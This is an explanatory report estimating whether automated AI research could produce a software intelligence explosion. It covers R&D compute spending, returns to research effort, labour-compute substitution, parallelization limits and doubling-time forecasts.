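Suppose a researcher thinks that a change to a language model's design will let it learn with less compute. The test that uses the least compute is to train two small models, one with the change and one without, and compare how well they predict text. Because a gain at small scale may shrink or grow at a larger one, the researcher repeats the comparison at several sizes, fits a scaling law to each design and extrapolates both curves to the size of the next frontier model. If the change still looks worthwhile, engineers try it together with other changes in a larger "derisking" run. The final training run then produces the model that the company releases.

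If the final run takes 10²⁶ operations, testing an idea by training a pair of models at each of 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations takes 2.2% as much compute. Testing 45 ideas therefore takes about as much compute as the final run. If the smallest pair were enough to judge an idea, the same compute would test 5,000 ideas. The amount of compute that AI research needs therefore depends heavily on how small a reliable experiment can be.

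Companies also use research compute to generate synthetic training data and to train models they never release. Failed jobs and debugging use some more.

### What AI companies spend

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with about 10% going to the final training runs of released models and the rest to experiments and other research. It took the total from press reports and estimated the cost of each final run separately. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Mid-range guesses of 65,000 chips, 120 days and $2 per chip-hour give a cost of about $370 million.

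The total is uncertain because it comes from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, with projections for the last quarter. But even if the final runs had cost twice the estimate, they would have taken only a fifth of the compute budget.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company released.

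| Company | Period of spending | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Much of MiniMax's higher share comes from one video model, whose training cost is very uncertain. A company behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, since it can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu also caution that these are shares of spending. Experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computing operations than of spending.

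Spending on compute has since grown greatly. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of its models, but does not separate experiments from final training runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public track AI development.

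The most useful figures for staff are again from OpenAI in 2024. Ho and Whitfill start with $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute is 59% of the total. When they count only research staff, include pay in shares and use a broader measure of research spending, compute's share rises to about 75%. They use the average, 67%. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which implies about the same split.

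The $1 billion excludes another $3 billion that OpenAI labelled as training compute, most of which probably also paid for experiments. We can check compute's share using Epoch AI's estimate, which leaves $4.5 billion after the final runs. If salaries are 40% of total pay, staff cost $1.75 billion and compute's share is 72%. Two thirds is therefore a reasonable figure for 2024, and perhaps slightly low.

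### Weighting each input by its share of spending

Cunningham and colleagues show that we can combine staff and compute into one measure of research effort by using their shares of spending as weights. If the last dollar spent on chips produced more research than the last dollar spent on staff, a company could get more research by moving money from staff to chips. A company that has found the best split therefore gets the same amount of research from the last dollar spent on either. If compute is two thirds of the budget at that split, 1% more compute costs two thirds of 1% of the budget and adds two thirds of 1% to research effort.

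The growth of effort is then

g_E = S_K g_K + S_L g_L

where K is experimental compute, L is research labour, each S is a share of spending and each g is a continuously compounded growth rate. The formula assumes that doubling both inputs doubles effort. This assumption is harmless, because λ can absorb any loss from duplicated work. It also assumes that companies choose their inputs well. If they misjudge the value of compute, the shares show what they believed and not what was true.

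Ho and Whitfill estimate that from late 2022, OpenAI's compute grew at a rate of 1.3 (3.7-fold a year) and its staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold). They put algorithmic progress at 1.1, or threefold a year. This gives

g_E = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15, and therefore r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

Counting only staff would have given 1.1/0.85, or 1.3. Including compute lowers the return because compute grew faster than staff.

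The true return may be even lower. Ho and Whitfill took the 1.3 from OpenAI's yearly spending on compute, but the formula requires the growth in the quantity of compute, and a dollar buys more compute every year. If operations per dollar doubled every two and a half years, as *GATE* assumes, compute grew at a rate of about 1.58 and the return would be 0.82.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute each grew about threefold a year. Because both inputs grew as fast as efficiency, the return to research is about 1 however the two are weighted. They leave out the compute used to run AI assistants for researchers, because its share of spending was probably still small in the years the data cover.

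That omission is harder to justify for 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude passed its monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares, in April. This value is at customer prices, so the compute cost Anthropic less. Still, if assistants averaged 5% of research spending while their use grew 100-fold in half a year, they would have added 0.46 to the yearly growth of effort. With algorithms still improving threefold a year, the return would fall from 1 to about 0.7. The calculation is unreliable for such sudden growth, but it shows that the weights from 2024 are already out of date.

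### The return to labour alone

A return of 0.96 describes what happens when staff and compute grow together. In a software-only acceleration only the AI labour grows. With fixed spending shares, effort is K^(S_K) × L^(S_L), an expression that economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. Holding K constant and letting L rise in proportion to A turns the law of motion into

(1/A)(dA/dt) ∝ A^(λ S_L − β)

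Growth speeds up only if r × S_L exceeds 1, where S_L is labour's share of spending. This is the earlier condition, r × s > 1, with S_L in place of s.

Labour's share is about a third, so Ho and Whitfill divide their returns by three. The 0.96 becomes 0.32, and the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, based on counts of papers, become 0.4 to 0.63. The upper ends of the three 90% intervals become 0.70, 0.90 and 1.07, so only the interval for language models includes a labour-only return above 1.

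The same test is easier for chips to pass. Because the semiconductor return already covers equipment, it needs only the multiplication by labour's share.

| Labour's share of research spending | Chips, r = 4.8 | AI, r = 1.2 | AI, r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.8 | 0.96 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 33% | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

For chips, the labour-only return stays above 1 as long as labour takes more than about 21% (1/4.8) of research spending. For AI, that threshold is between 53% and 83%. With OpenAI's split between people and equipment, the labour-only return would therefore still be above 1 for chip research but well below 1 for AI research.

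Both comparisons assume that the spending shares stay fixed however large the AI workforce becomes. This is a strong assumption in both fields, because chip engineers still have to wait for wafers and machines, while researchers in AI might find ways to get by with fewer experiments or might run out of compute to test their ideas.

### How easily labour can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to the cost of staff. If σ is 1, a company that minimises its costs will use twice as much compute per researcher, and compute's share of spending will not change. If σ is 2, it will use four times as much, and compute's share will rise. If σ is 0.5, it will use only about 1.4 times as much, because extra chips are of little use without people to run the experiments, and compute's share will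 fall.

The usual formula for research effort with a constant σ is

E = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If K and L both start at 1, γ is compute's initial share of spending. When γ is a half and σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and increasing L to 10 while K stays at 1 raises effort from 1 to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. Even unlimited labour could not raise it above 1/0.5, or 2. The table gives the increase in effort for other values.

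| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, economists call the inputs complements. Effort has a ceiling, and once AI labour has pushed effort close to it, progress slows as ideas get harder to find. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes. Labour can eventually do almost all of the work, so the return to labour approaches the full r and the threefold correction gradually disappears.

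The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. With γ at two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 when σ is 0.83, and from 5.7 to 2.8 when σ is 0.71.

### Estimating σ from what AI companies bought

The only direct estimates for AI come from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. For a company that minimises its costs,

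ln(K/L) = σ ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

so σ is the slope of the line through the data. They allowed each company its own constant, so that lasting differences between companies would not affect the slope.

This gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. Compute had become much cheaper, and the companies had responded by using so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending rose. If σ is 2.58, halving the relative price of compute leads a company to use six times as much per researcher. Labour and compute would then be strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an acceleration.

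However, the useful input may be experiments rather than operations. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while frontier training runs become 100 times larger. An experiment at 1% of frontier scale then costs ten times as much as before. In a second version of the model, Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, which they calculated by dividing research compute by the compute used for training.

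By this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to staff, yet the companies were spending a larger share of their money on them, which suggests they had no good substitute for experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more frontier experiments.

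The same purchases therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments have to grow with frontier training runs to be useful. Whitfill and Wu note that if raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate so much. This favours the frontier version, although the data for it are worse.

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The frontier version divides research compute by training compute, so the number of frontier experiments is constant by assumption. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 instead suggest that about nine times as much was spent on experiments and other research as on final runs. Assuming the wrong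 ratio would not bias σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

The staff data have a similar weakness, since they do not separate researchers from other employees. The study also has fewer than 30 observations, and most of the variation comes from one trend, the growth of training runs. It is more useful for identifying which question to ask than for estimating σ.

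### Davidson's case against a hard bottleneck

Davidson addresses a version of the bottleneck argument that borrows σ from other industries. A study of American manufacturing put σ between labour and equipment at about 0.7, and other economic estimates range from roughly 0.45 to 0.87. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that, with equal weights, these estimates would cap the speed of AI progress at between about 2 and 100 times the current pace. The manufacturing estimate gives a cap of about 6 times.

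Davidson doubts that such estimates carry over to AI research. Most of them measure what happens within a year or so, when a factory has little time to reorganise. Over longer periods σ appears to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms invent new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. AI researchers that think quickly might reorganise in days or weeks. The estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varied by about a factor of two, while full automation could raise it by several orders of magnitude.

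These points make the manufacturing figure less reliable, but they don't show that the figure for AI is higher. Extrapolating a σ of 1 by several orders of magnitude is just as risky. Reorganising research may itself require experiments, and those don't run faster just because the AI systems planning them do.

A stronger argument is that economic estimates describe what happens when a firm adds workers, not when its workers become more able. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. If that is right, a σ of 0.7 is too low, because it would cap the gain at 5.7-fold even with unlimited labour. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and the respondents may have assumed that these researchers would each have as much compute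 as top researchers usually get.

Davidson also considers the limits implausible. He argues that with trillions of superintelligent researchers and today's chips, progress would surely be more than 10 times as fast, and probably more than 30 times. The researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software, whereas a washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities. From this he infers that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. That range depends on giving compute and labour equal weight. If compute has a weight of two thirds, a 30-fold limit requires σ to be at least 0.89. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower limit.

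He adds that developers need only one good route to better AI. If architecture research runs short of compute, AI workers might make progress by designing better training data or by improving the software that lets a model use tools. They would shift towards whatever work needed the fewest experiments. This makes a complete halt less likely, but the remaining routes may have lower returns.

Davidson expects bottlenecks to matter little early on, while total cognitive labour is up to 1,000 times the human contribution. But in the formula, multiplying labour by 1,000 raises effort 32-fold if σ is 1 and only 10-fold if it is 0.83, a difference large enough to affect any forecast of speed.

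### Whether better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Another of Davidson's replies would remove the threefold correction. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. In a software-only acceleration, both inputs would therefore grow, as A × L and A × K. Since doubling both inputs doubles effort, effort would be proportional to A whatever the value of σ, and the threshold for r would return to 1.

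The reply fails if researchers need experiments near the frontier. Better algorithms improve the frontier model as well as the experiments, so an experiment that uses 1% of a company's compute still uses 1% afterwards. This is why algorithmic efficiency cancels out in Whitfill and Wu's frontier version.

Davidson answers that researchers might extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. For this to help, experiments have to keep shrinking as a fraction of frontier scale. A company that can learn what it needs at a thousandth of frontier scale can run many experiments, but that number stays constant unless its methods of extrapolation keep improving.

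He also points out that over the past ten years, frontier training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. If σ had been close to zero, that shortage should have held progress back no matter how many people the companies hired. The argument is weaker against a σ of 0.7, because growing research teams could have made up for part of the shortage. Some of the measured progress may also have come from larger scale rather than new ideas.

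The answer may lie somewhere between the two positions. Let q be the percentage by which the number of useful experiments rises when efficiency rises by 1%. It is 1 if experiments get cheaper in full proportion to efficiency and 0 if they have to stay at a fixed fraction of the frontier. With fixed spending shares, acceleration requires

r × (S_L + q S_K) > 1

If compute's share is two thirds, q must exceed 0.29 if the return, r, is 1.9, and 0.75 if r is 1.2. At the higher estimates of r, the compute that experiments need would only have to fall about a third as fast as algorithms improve. With Ho and Whitfill's own figure of 0.96 for r, even a q of 1 is not quite enough.

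Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, AI systems could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. If better algorithms raised it threefold a year, the same gain would take over ten years.

### A much smaller weight for compute

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, reach a result that favours labour. They model the output of AI research over five decades as

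Y = constant × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Here K is the stock of computing power in the United States and L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts. They compare the result with AI papers, patents, chess ratings, test scores and their own index, which combines results on thousands of benchmarks.

If labour really had 80% of the weight, the labour-only return for AI would be between 0.96 and 1.5, and a software-only acceleration would be plausible even if experiments never got cheaper. But Douglas and Verstyuk took the 0.2 from national statistics on firms that provide research and development services, not from data on AI. Pay accounts for about 80% of the value those firms add. They then checked that a model with this weight fits the history of AI reasonably well.

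A weight of 0.2 fits papers and patents best. They have doubled about every ten years, while computing power doubled about every two, so a weight of 0.2 accounts for their growth from compute alone. The benchmark index doubled every two and a half to three years. Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds would produce a doubling every three years, also without any contribution from extra staff. The measures closest to actual AI performance therefore fit Ho and Whitfill's weight at least as well as they fit 0.2.

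Douglas and Verstyuk prefer another explanation. They assumed that AI research always used the same fraction of the country's computing power, but that fraction has probably risen. As a rough guide, Nvidia's revenue grew from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Faster growth in AI compute would explain the faster progress without a larger weight. Their data cannot separate the two explanations.

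The difference between 20% and two thirds may also reflect a real change. For most of the five decades, AI researchers worked in ordinary laboratories where people were the main expense. For a forecast that starts from today's AI companies, their spending is the better guide.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Past purchases are a poor way to measure σ because prices, staff and training runs all changed together. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves an algorithm. They also suggest training models at many scales to see how often a gain in a small run carries over to a large one, which would show whether research needs near-frontier experiments. Only a few companies have enough compute to run that test at the frontier.

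Cunningham and colleagues propose varying both the labour and the compute that each team receives. Because this is expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking research managers to estimate how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

Those three answers are enough to work out σ. If the product of the two separate speed-ups equals the joint speed-up, σ is 1. If the product is smaller, labour and compute are complements, and if it is larger, they are substitutes. Suppose a manager answers 1.2 times for researchers, 1.5 times for compute and 2 times for both. The product is 1.8, and solving the formula for effort gives a σ of 0.5 and a weight of two thirds on compute. With compute fixed, even unlimited researchers could make progress only 1.5 times as fast.

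But answers of 1.26 and 1.59 would give a σ of 1 and no limit, and no manager can guess that precisely. A trial with ten times the labour would separate the two cases much better, since progress would be 2.2 times as fast if σ is 1 and 1.4 times as fast in the other case. Hiring ten times as many people for an experiment is impractical, but a company could run ten times as many AI agents on the same research problem while holding the compute for experiments fixed.

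## Accounting for duplicated work, waiting time and tasks AI cannot do

Even a test with ten times as many agents would be small compared with full automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to a working day. If expert-level AI researchers used about as many tokens for a day's work, OpenAI could run 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

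The semiconductor data include no 100-fold rise in research effort within a few months. Effort grew 6.8% a year, and at that rate a 100-fold rise takes 68 years, longer than the 43 years the data cover. Even at the 2.3-fold yearly growth of OpenAI's staff, it would take five and a half years. During a slow expansion, researchers have time to divide up the work, finish long experiments and hire people for every kind of task. They may not have that time if effort rises 100-fold in a few months.

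### Duplicated work

Suppose 100 researchers each pick one of 100 equally promising ideas at random, without talking to each other. On average they test 63 of the ideas, because some researchers pick the same one. Twice as many researchers would test 87, or 37% more, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.45 in the law of motion.

A sudden increase in researchers speeds up progress less when λ is lower. With 100 times as many researchers, progress is 100 times as fast if λ is 1, 32 times as fast if it is 0.75, and 6 times as fast if it is 0.39, the estimate for Stockfish. The chip record fits all three values, because each can be paired with a β that keeps the return at 5. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for research in general.

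Chan and colleagues average the estimates for three fields of AI research and get a λ of 1.40, about as high as the doubtful figure for computer vision. With that λ, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before, compared with 87% if λ were 0.75 and the return stayed the same.

A constant λ may still be too optimistic. In the example, 10,000 researchers would test all 100 ideas, only 58% more than the first 100 researchers tested, whereas a λ of 0.45 predicts an eightfold increase.

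Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that every field has a limit of this kind. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, usually over several rounds. Trammell calls anything that raises the limit, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents, "parallelization technology".

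In this model, effective research effort equals the effort available, up to a limit on how much the field can use at once. If the limit rises at least as fast as the workforce, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly, an explosion can still happen but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

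To put this into the law of motion, let p be the percentage by which the limit rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Once the limit binds, acceleration requires r × p to exceed 1. If p is 0.5, r must exceed 2, so a return of 4.8 is enough but a return of 1.5 is too low.

AI research has limits of this kind for two reasons. Many calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so extra chips let a company run more experiments at once without necessarily finishing any of them sooner. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating them. AI workers should find this easier than people do, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without months of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, and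 Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Current agents do not coordinate well. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) found that leading coding agents start with varied ideas but gradually narrow to mostly adjusting settings. They also leave chips idle by running experiments one at a time when they could run them simultaneously. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), progress levelled off under a fixed budget, whether one agent ran longer or several ran in parallel. A team whose agents communicated and periodically forgot their history did 10% better on average than strong parallel teams.

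*AReaL-RSI* (2026) tested agents on speeding up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. Agents that shared their results and had specialised roles produced kernels that took 2% to 28% less time to run than those of agents working independently. Better organisation helps, but it would have to keep improving to keep up with a workforce 100 times larger. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, instead expects more repetition as companies add agents and compute.

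Trammell thinks that in the past, a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing up their work. If that was true of chips, their return of 5 was measured when this difficulty was not the main limit, so it is too high an estimate for a sudden expansion of research.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and the same amount of time to work on it. If 1,000 agents achieved little more than 100, and better coordination software did not change this, the limit would be serious. As a human baseline for such a test, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that each further 1% improvement to NanoGPT costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

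### Waiting for the next generation

Shulman expected software to lead hardware because better algorithms can run on existing chips, while better chip designs help only once new chips are made. Suppose a company adds a third to its stock of chips each year, and a new design makes the added chips twice as fast as the old ones. After a year the new chips are a quarter of the stock, and the average chip is only 25% faster.

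Such lags do not change the return when effort grows steadily, but they slow the feedback from better technology to faster research. In this respect, the chip record understates what to expect in AI, where an improvement can reach researchers much sooner.

Some software improvements also involve waiting. A new model architecture helps only after developers have trained a model that uses it, and Chan and colleagues note that frontier training runs can take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model through post-training. More efficient training also shortens the time needed to reach a given ability, but it is unclear how much either approach can reduce the wait.

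The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time taken by one round of improvement the generation time. The law of motion treats progress as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. Ord counts rounds instead:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Here A_n is performance after n rounds, and f(A_n) is the gain from the next round. Each gain is finite, so performance can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds finish before then. For that to happen, the generation times must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

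Yudkowsky's digital chip engineers meet this condition because each of their rounds takes half as long as the last. If the nth round instead took 12/n months, the first four rounds would take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. The first 10 rounds would take 35 months in total and the first 100 would take 62, and the total would keep growing without limit. Performance would therefore be finite at every date, however large the gain in each round.

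A minimum generation time also rules out infinite growth in a finite time. Suppose each round doubles efficiency and takes half as long as the last, until it reaches a three-month minimum for training. The rounds take 12, 6, 3, 3 and 3 months, and so on. Efficiency rises 16-fold in the first 24 months and 16-fold every year after that. Progress speeds up from one doubling a year to four, then stays at that rate.

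Progress can still accelerate if each round brings a larger gain than the last. If four three-month rounds multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16, the total gain in a year is 1,024-fold. A three-month training run therefore does not by itself prevent very fast progress. However, a company would have to find more and more improvements between training runs, without help from the better model those improvements will produce.

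Ord notes that feedback loops in AI differ greatly in length. Developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades and improving pre-training takes months, but an agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds. He expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly because they change only a small part of the system. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate as AI takes over the research, settle at a much faster exponential rate once the time between generations stops falling, and then level off.

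Ord also warns that a return above 1, measured over a few years, is only limited evidence that growth is heading towards infinity, because that depends on the whole future path of gains and generation times. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning in post-training. If the interval between the models that do a company's research stayed near three months while the models improved greatly, software would have lost some of its advantage over chips.

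### Tasks that only people can do

When chip firms expanded, they could hire people for every part of the work, but AI systems add effort only to the tasks they can do. How much that added effort speeds up research depends on whether the tasks are complements, as labour and compute may be.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out an example in which a third of research spending goes to machines and two thirds to staff, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If the machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. This is the product of two gains of 1.5 times each, the first because those tasks would no longer hold back the rest, and the second because the money once spent on machines could pay for 1.5 times as much staff.

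If AI also took over a quarter of the human tasks, the limit would rise to 4 times the original pace. If it took over 90% of them, the limit would be 225 times the original pace, because staff could concentrate on the remaining tenth. The last few tasks therefore have a large effect on the limit. Jones expects the limits to be much higher in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as mathematics and software design, than in drug development or particle physics.

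Tadepalli uses a similar model to separate running more AI workers from widening what they can do. Let L be the number of human researchers, X the number of AI workers, measured in researcher-equivalents, and α the share of tasks that AI can do. With σ at 0.5, research capacity is

R = 1 / (α²/X + (1 − α)²/L)

as long as each automated task gets at least as much labour as each human one. Otherwise people help with the automated tasks, and capacity is simply L + X. The table applies this to a company with 1,000 human researchers.

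| AI workers | Tasks AI can do | Research capacity, in researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 3,960 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 55,200 |

Running 100 times as many AI workers barely doubles research capacity, and raising the share of tasks that AI can do to 90% adds nothing on its own. Doing both raises capacity about 28-fold. Even with unlimited AI workers, capacity could not exceed L/(1 − α)², which is 4,000 researchers when AI can do half the tasks and 100,000 when it can do 90%.

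Tadepalli estimates how fast this ceiling rises from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which has recently doubled every 131 days. He attributes 46% of this growth to software. He also estimates, from the lengths of 96 test tasks, that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Together, these figures imply that software alone shrinks the human share of research by about 69% a year. With σ at 0.61, the ceiling rises fast enough to give the capability return of 3.45. If σ were 0, so that no task could make up for another, the return would still be about 1.35.

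But AI may not take over research tasks in order of length. A person can choose a research direction in an afternoon, but that might be harder for AI than a week of programming. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experimental compute, and if AI becomes better than the best people at a task, the model counts this only as greater efficiency. In his simulations, the returns to efficiency and capability both exceed 1 in 49% of cases. He cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

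The chip figure is too high for AI research as long as people have to do some essential tasks, because applying it means assuming that effort can grow on every task. The problem would be worse in an automated chip industry, which also requires physical work in laboratories and plants.

Companies could measure the bottleneck by tracking how much staff time goes to tasks that AI cannot do. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but has published only aggregate shares. If a company ran many more AI workers but its progress hardly sped up, and its staff spent nearly all their time on a few categories, those tasks would probably be limiting progress.

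### Test results and data from the world

Many ideas in AI research can be tested by running code, to see whether a program works or whether a new training method lowers a model's loss. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that spent two weeks trying to train NanoGPT to a target loss in fewer steps. They made about 10,000 training runs and beat the human record of 2,990 steps by 60 steps.

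Chip engineers cannot get results that quickly because each wafer spends about three months in the plant. The chip record therefore underestimates the speed of research when a computer can check the work. But all those runs produced a gain of only 2%, so fast testing does not guarantee large improvements.

A model may also score better without becoming more useful. Lambert argues that agents are good at improving one number, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. In his view, most of the difficulty of post-training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at other things. Finding out whether people get more done with a new model can take much longer than measuring its loss.

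Models also need training data. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, a model can generate its own problems and learn from the answers that pass a check, but in biology, training may have to wait for laboratory results.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on an AI news site, presents two opposing views of how much this will slow AI down. Tom Davidson expects automated researchers to find a way for AI to learn from far less data. Human learning shows that this is possible, since a teenager can learn to drive with only about 20 hours of practice. A system that learned this efficiently in digital environments might need only a little real-world data to master other fields.

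Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks much of the necessary data does not exist yet, because running large computing clusters and choosing good research projects depend on experience that nobody has written down. Reed suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt would fail. He expects such delays to lengthen an AI takeoff by several years.

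Builders of training environments already face a shortage of experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds these environments for AI developers, says that creating tasks to teach models to resist malicious instructions requires specialists in attacking AI systems, and that only a limited number are available to hire.

Progress in chips depended less on new data from the fields where they were used. A faster processor can run medical software faster without any new knowledge of medicine, but an AI system may need new data to become a better doctor. Applying the semiconductor figure to AI would therefore overestimate how quickly AI would improve across all fields, even if algorithms for tasks with checkable answers improve faster than chips did.

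AI companies could test Davidson's view by recording how much new human data each generation of models needs to reach a given level in a field where results take months. If he is right, that amount should fall steeply as AI takes over more of the research.

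## Turning the estimates into a forecast

The simplest forecast assumes that AI systems do all of the research and that no delay or shortage holds them back. With a constant stock of chips, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, A, then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so

length of the next doubling = 2^(β−λ) × length of the last one

### Four cases

The table applies this rule to four pairs of values. The first two use the chip return of 4.8, with λ at 1 and then 0.5. The third uses Chan and colleagues' averages across three fields of AI research. The fourth keeps those averages but gives labour only a third of the weight, roughly its share of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, because experimental compute would stay fixed.

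The first doubling takes 4.5 months in every case. The chip rows therefore show how AI would improve if its research had the same exponents as chip research.

| Case | λ | β | Return | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to improve 32-fold | Time to improve 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, λ at 1 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 4.8 | 0.58 | 10 months | 11 months |
| Chips, λ at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.105 | 4.8 | 0.76 | 14 months | 18 months |
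| AI | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.4 | 0.76 | 14 months | 18 months |
| AI, labour at a third of the weight | 0.47 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 1.46 | 4.6 years | 35 years |

The return determines whether the doublings get shorter or longer, but it does not determine how quickly they do so. The second and third cases follow almost the same path, although one return is more than three times the other. We can see why by rewriting the difference between the exponents:

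λ − β = λ(1 − 1/r)

Once the return r is well above 1, the speed of an explosion depends mostly on λ. If λ is 1, lowering r from 4.8 to 2 raises the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one from 0.58 to 0.71. Keeping r at 4.8 and halving λ raises it from 0.58 to 0.76. The high return in semiconductors is therefore less useful than λ for predicting the speed, and the chip data do not measure λ.

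Anyone who forecasts from the return alone has to assume a value for λ. Forethought gives an example in which software first doubles in a month and each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. This corresponds to a return of 3 and a λ of 1. With the same return and a λ of 0.5, those four doublings would take 24, 19, 15 and 12 days.

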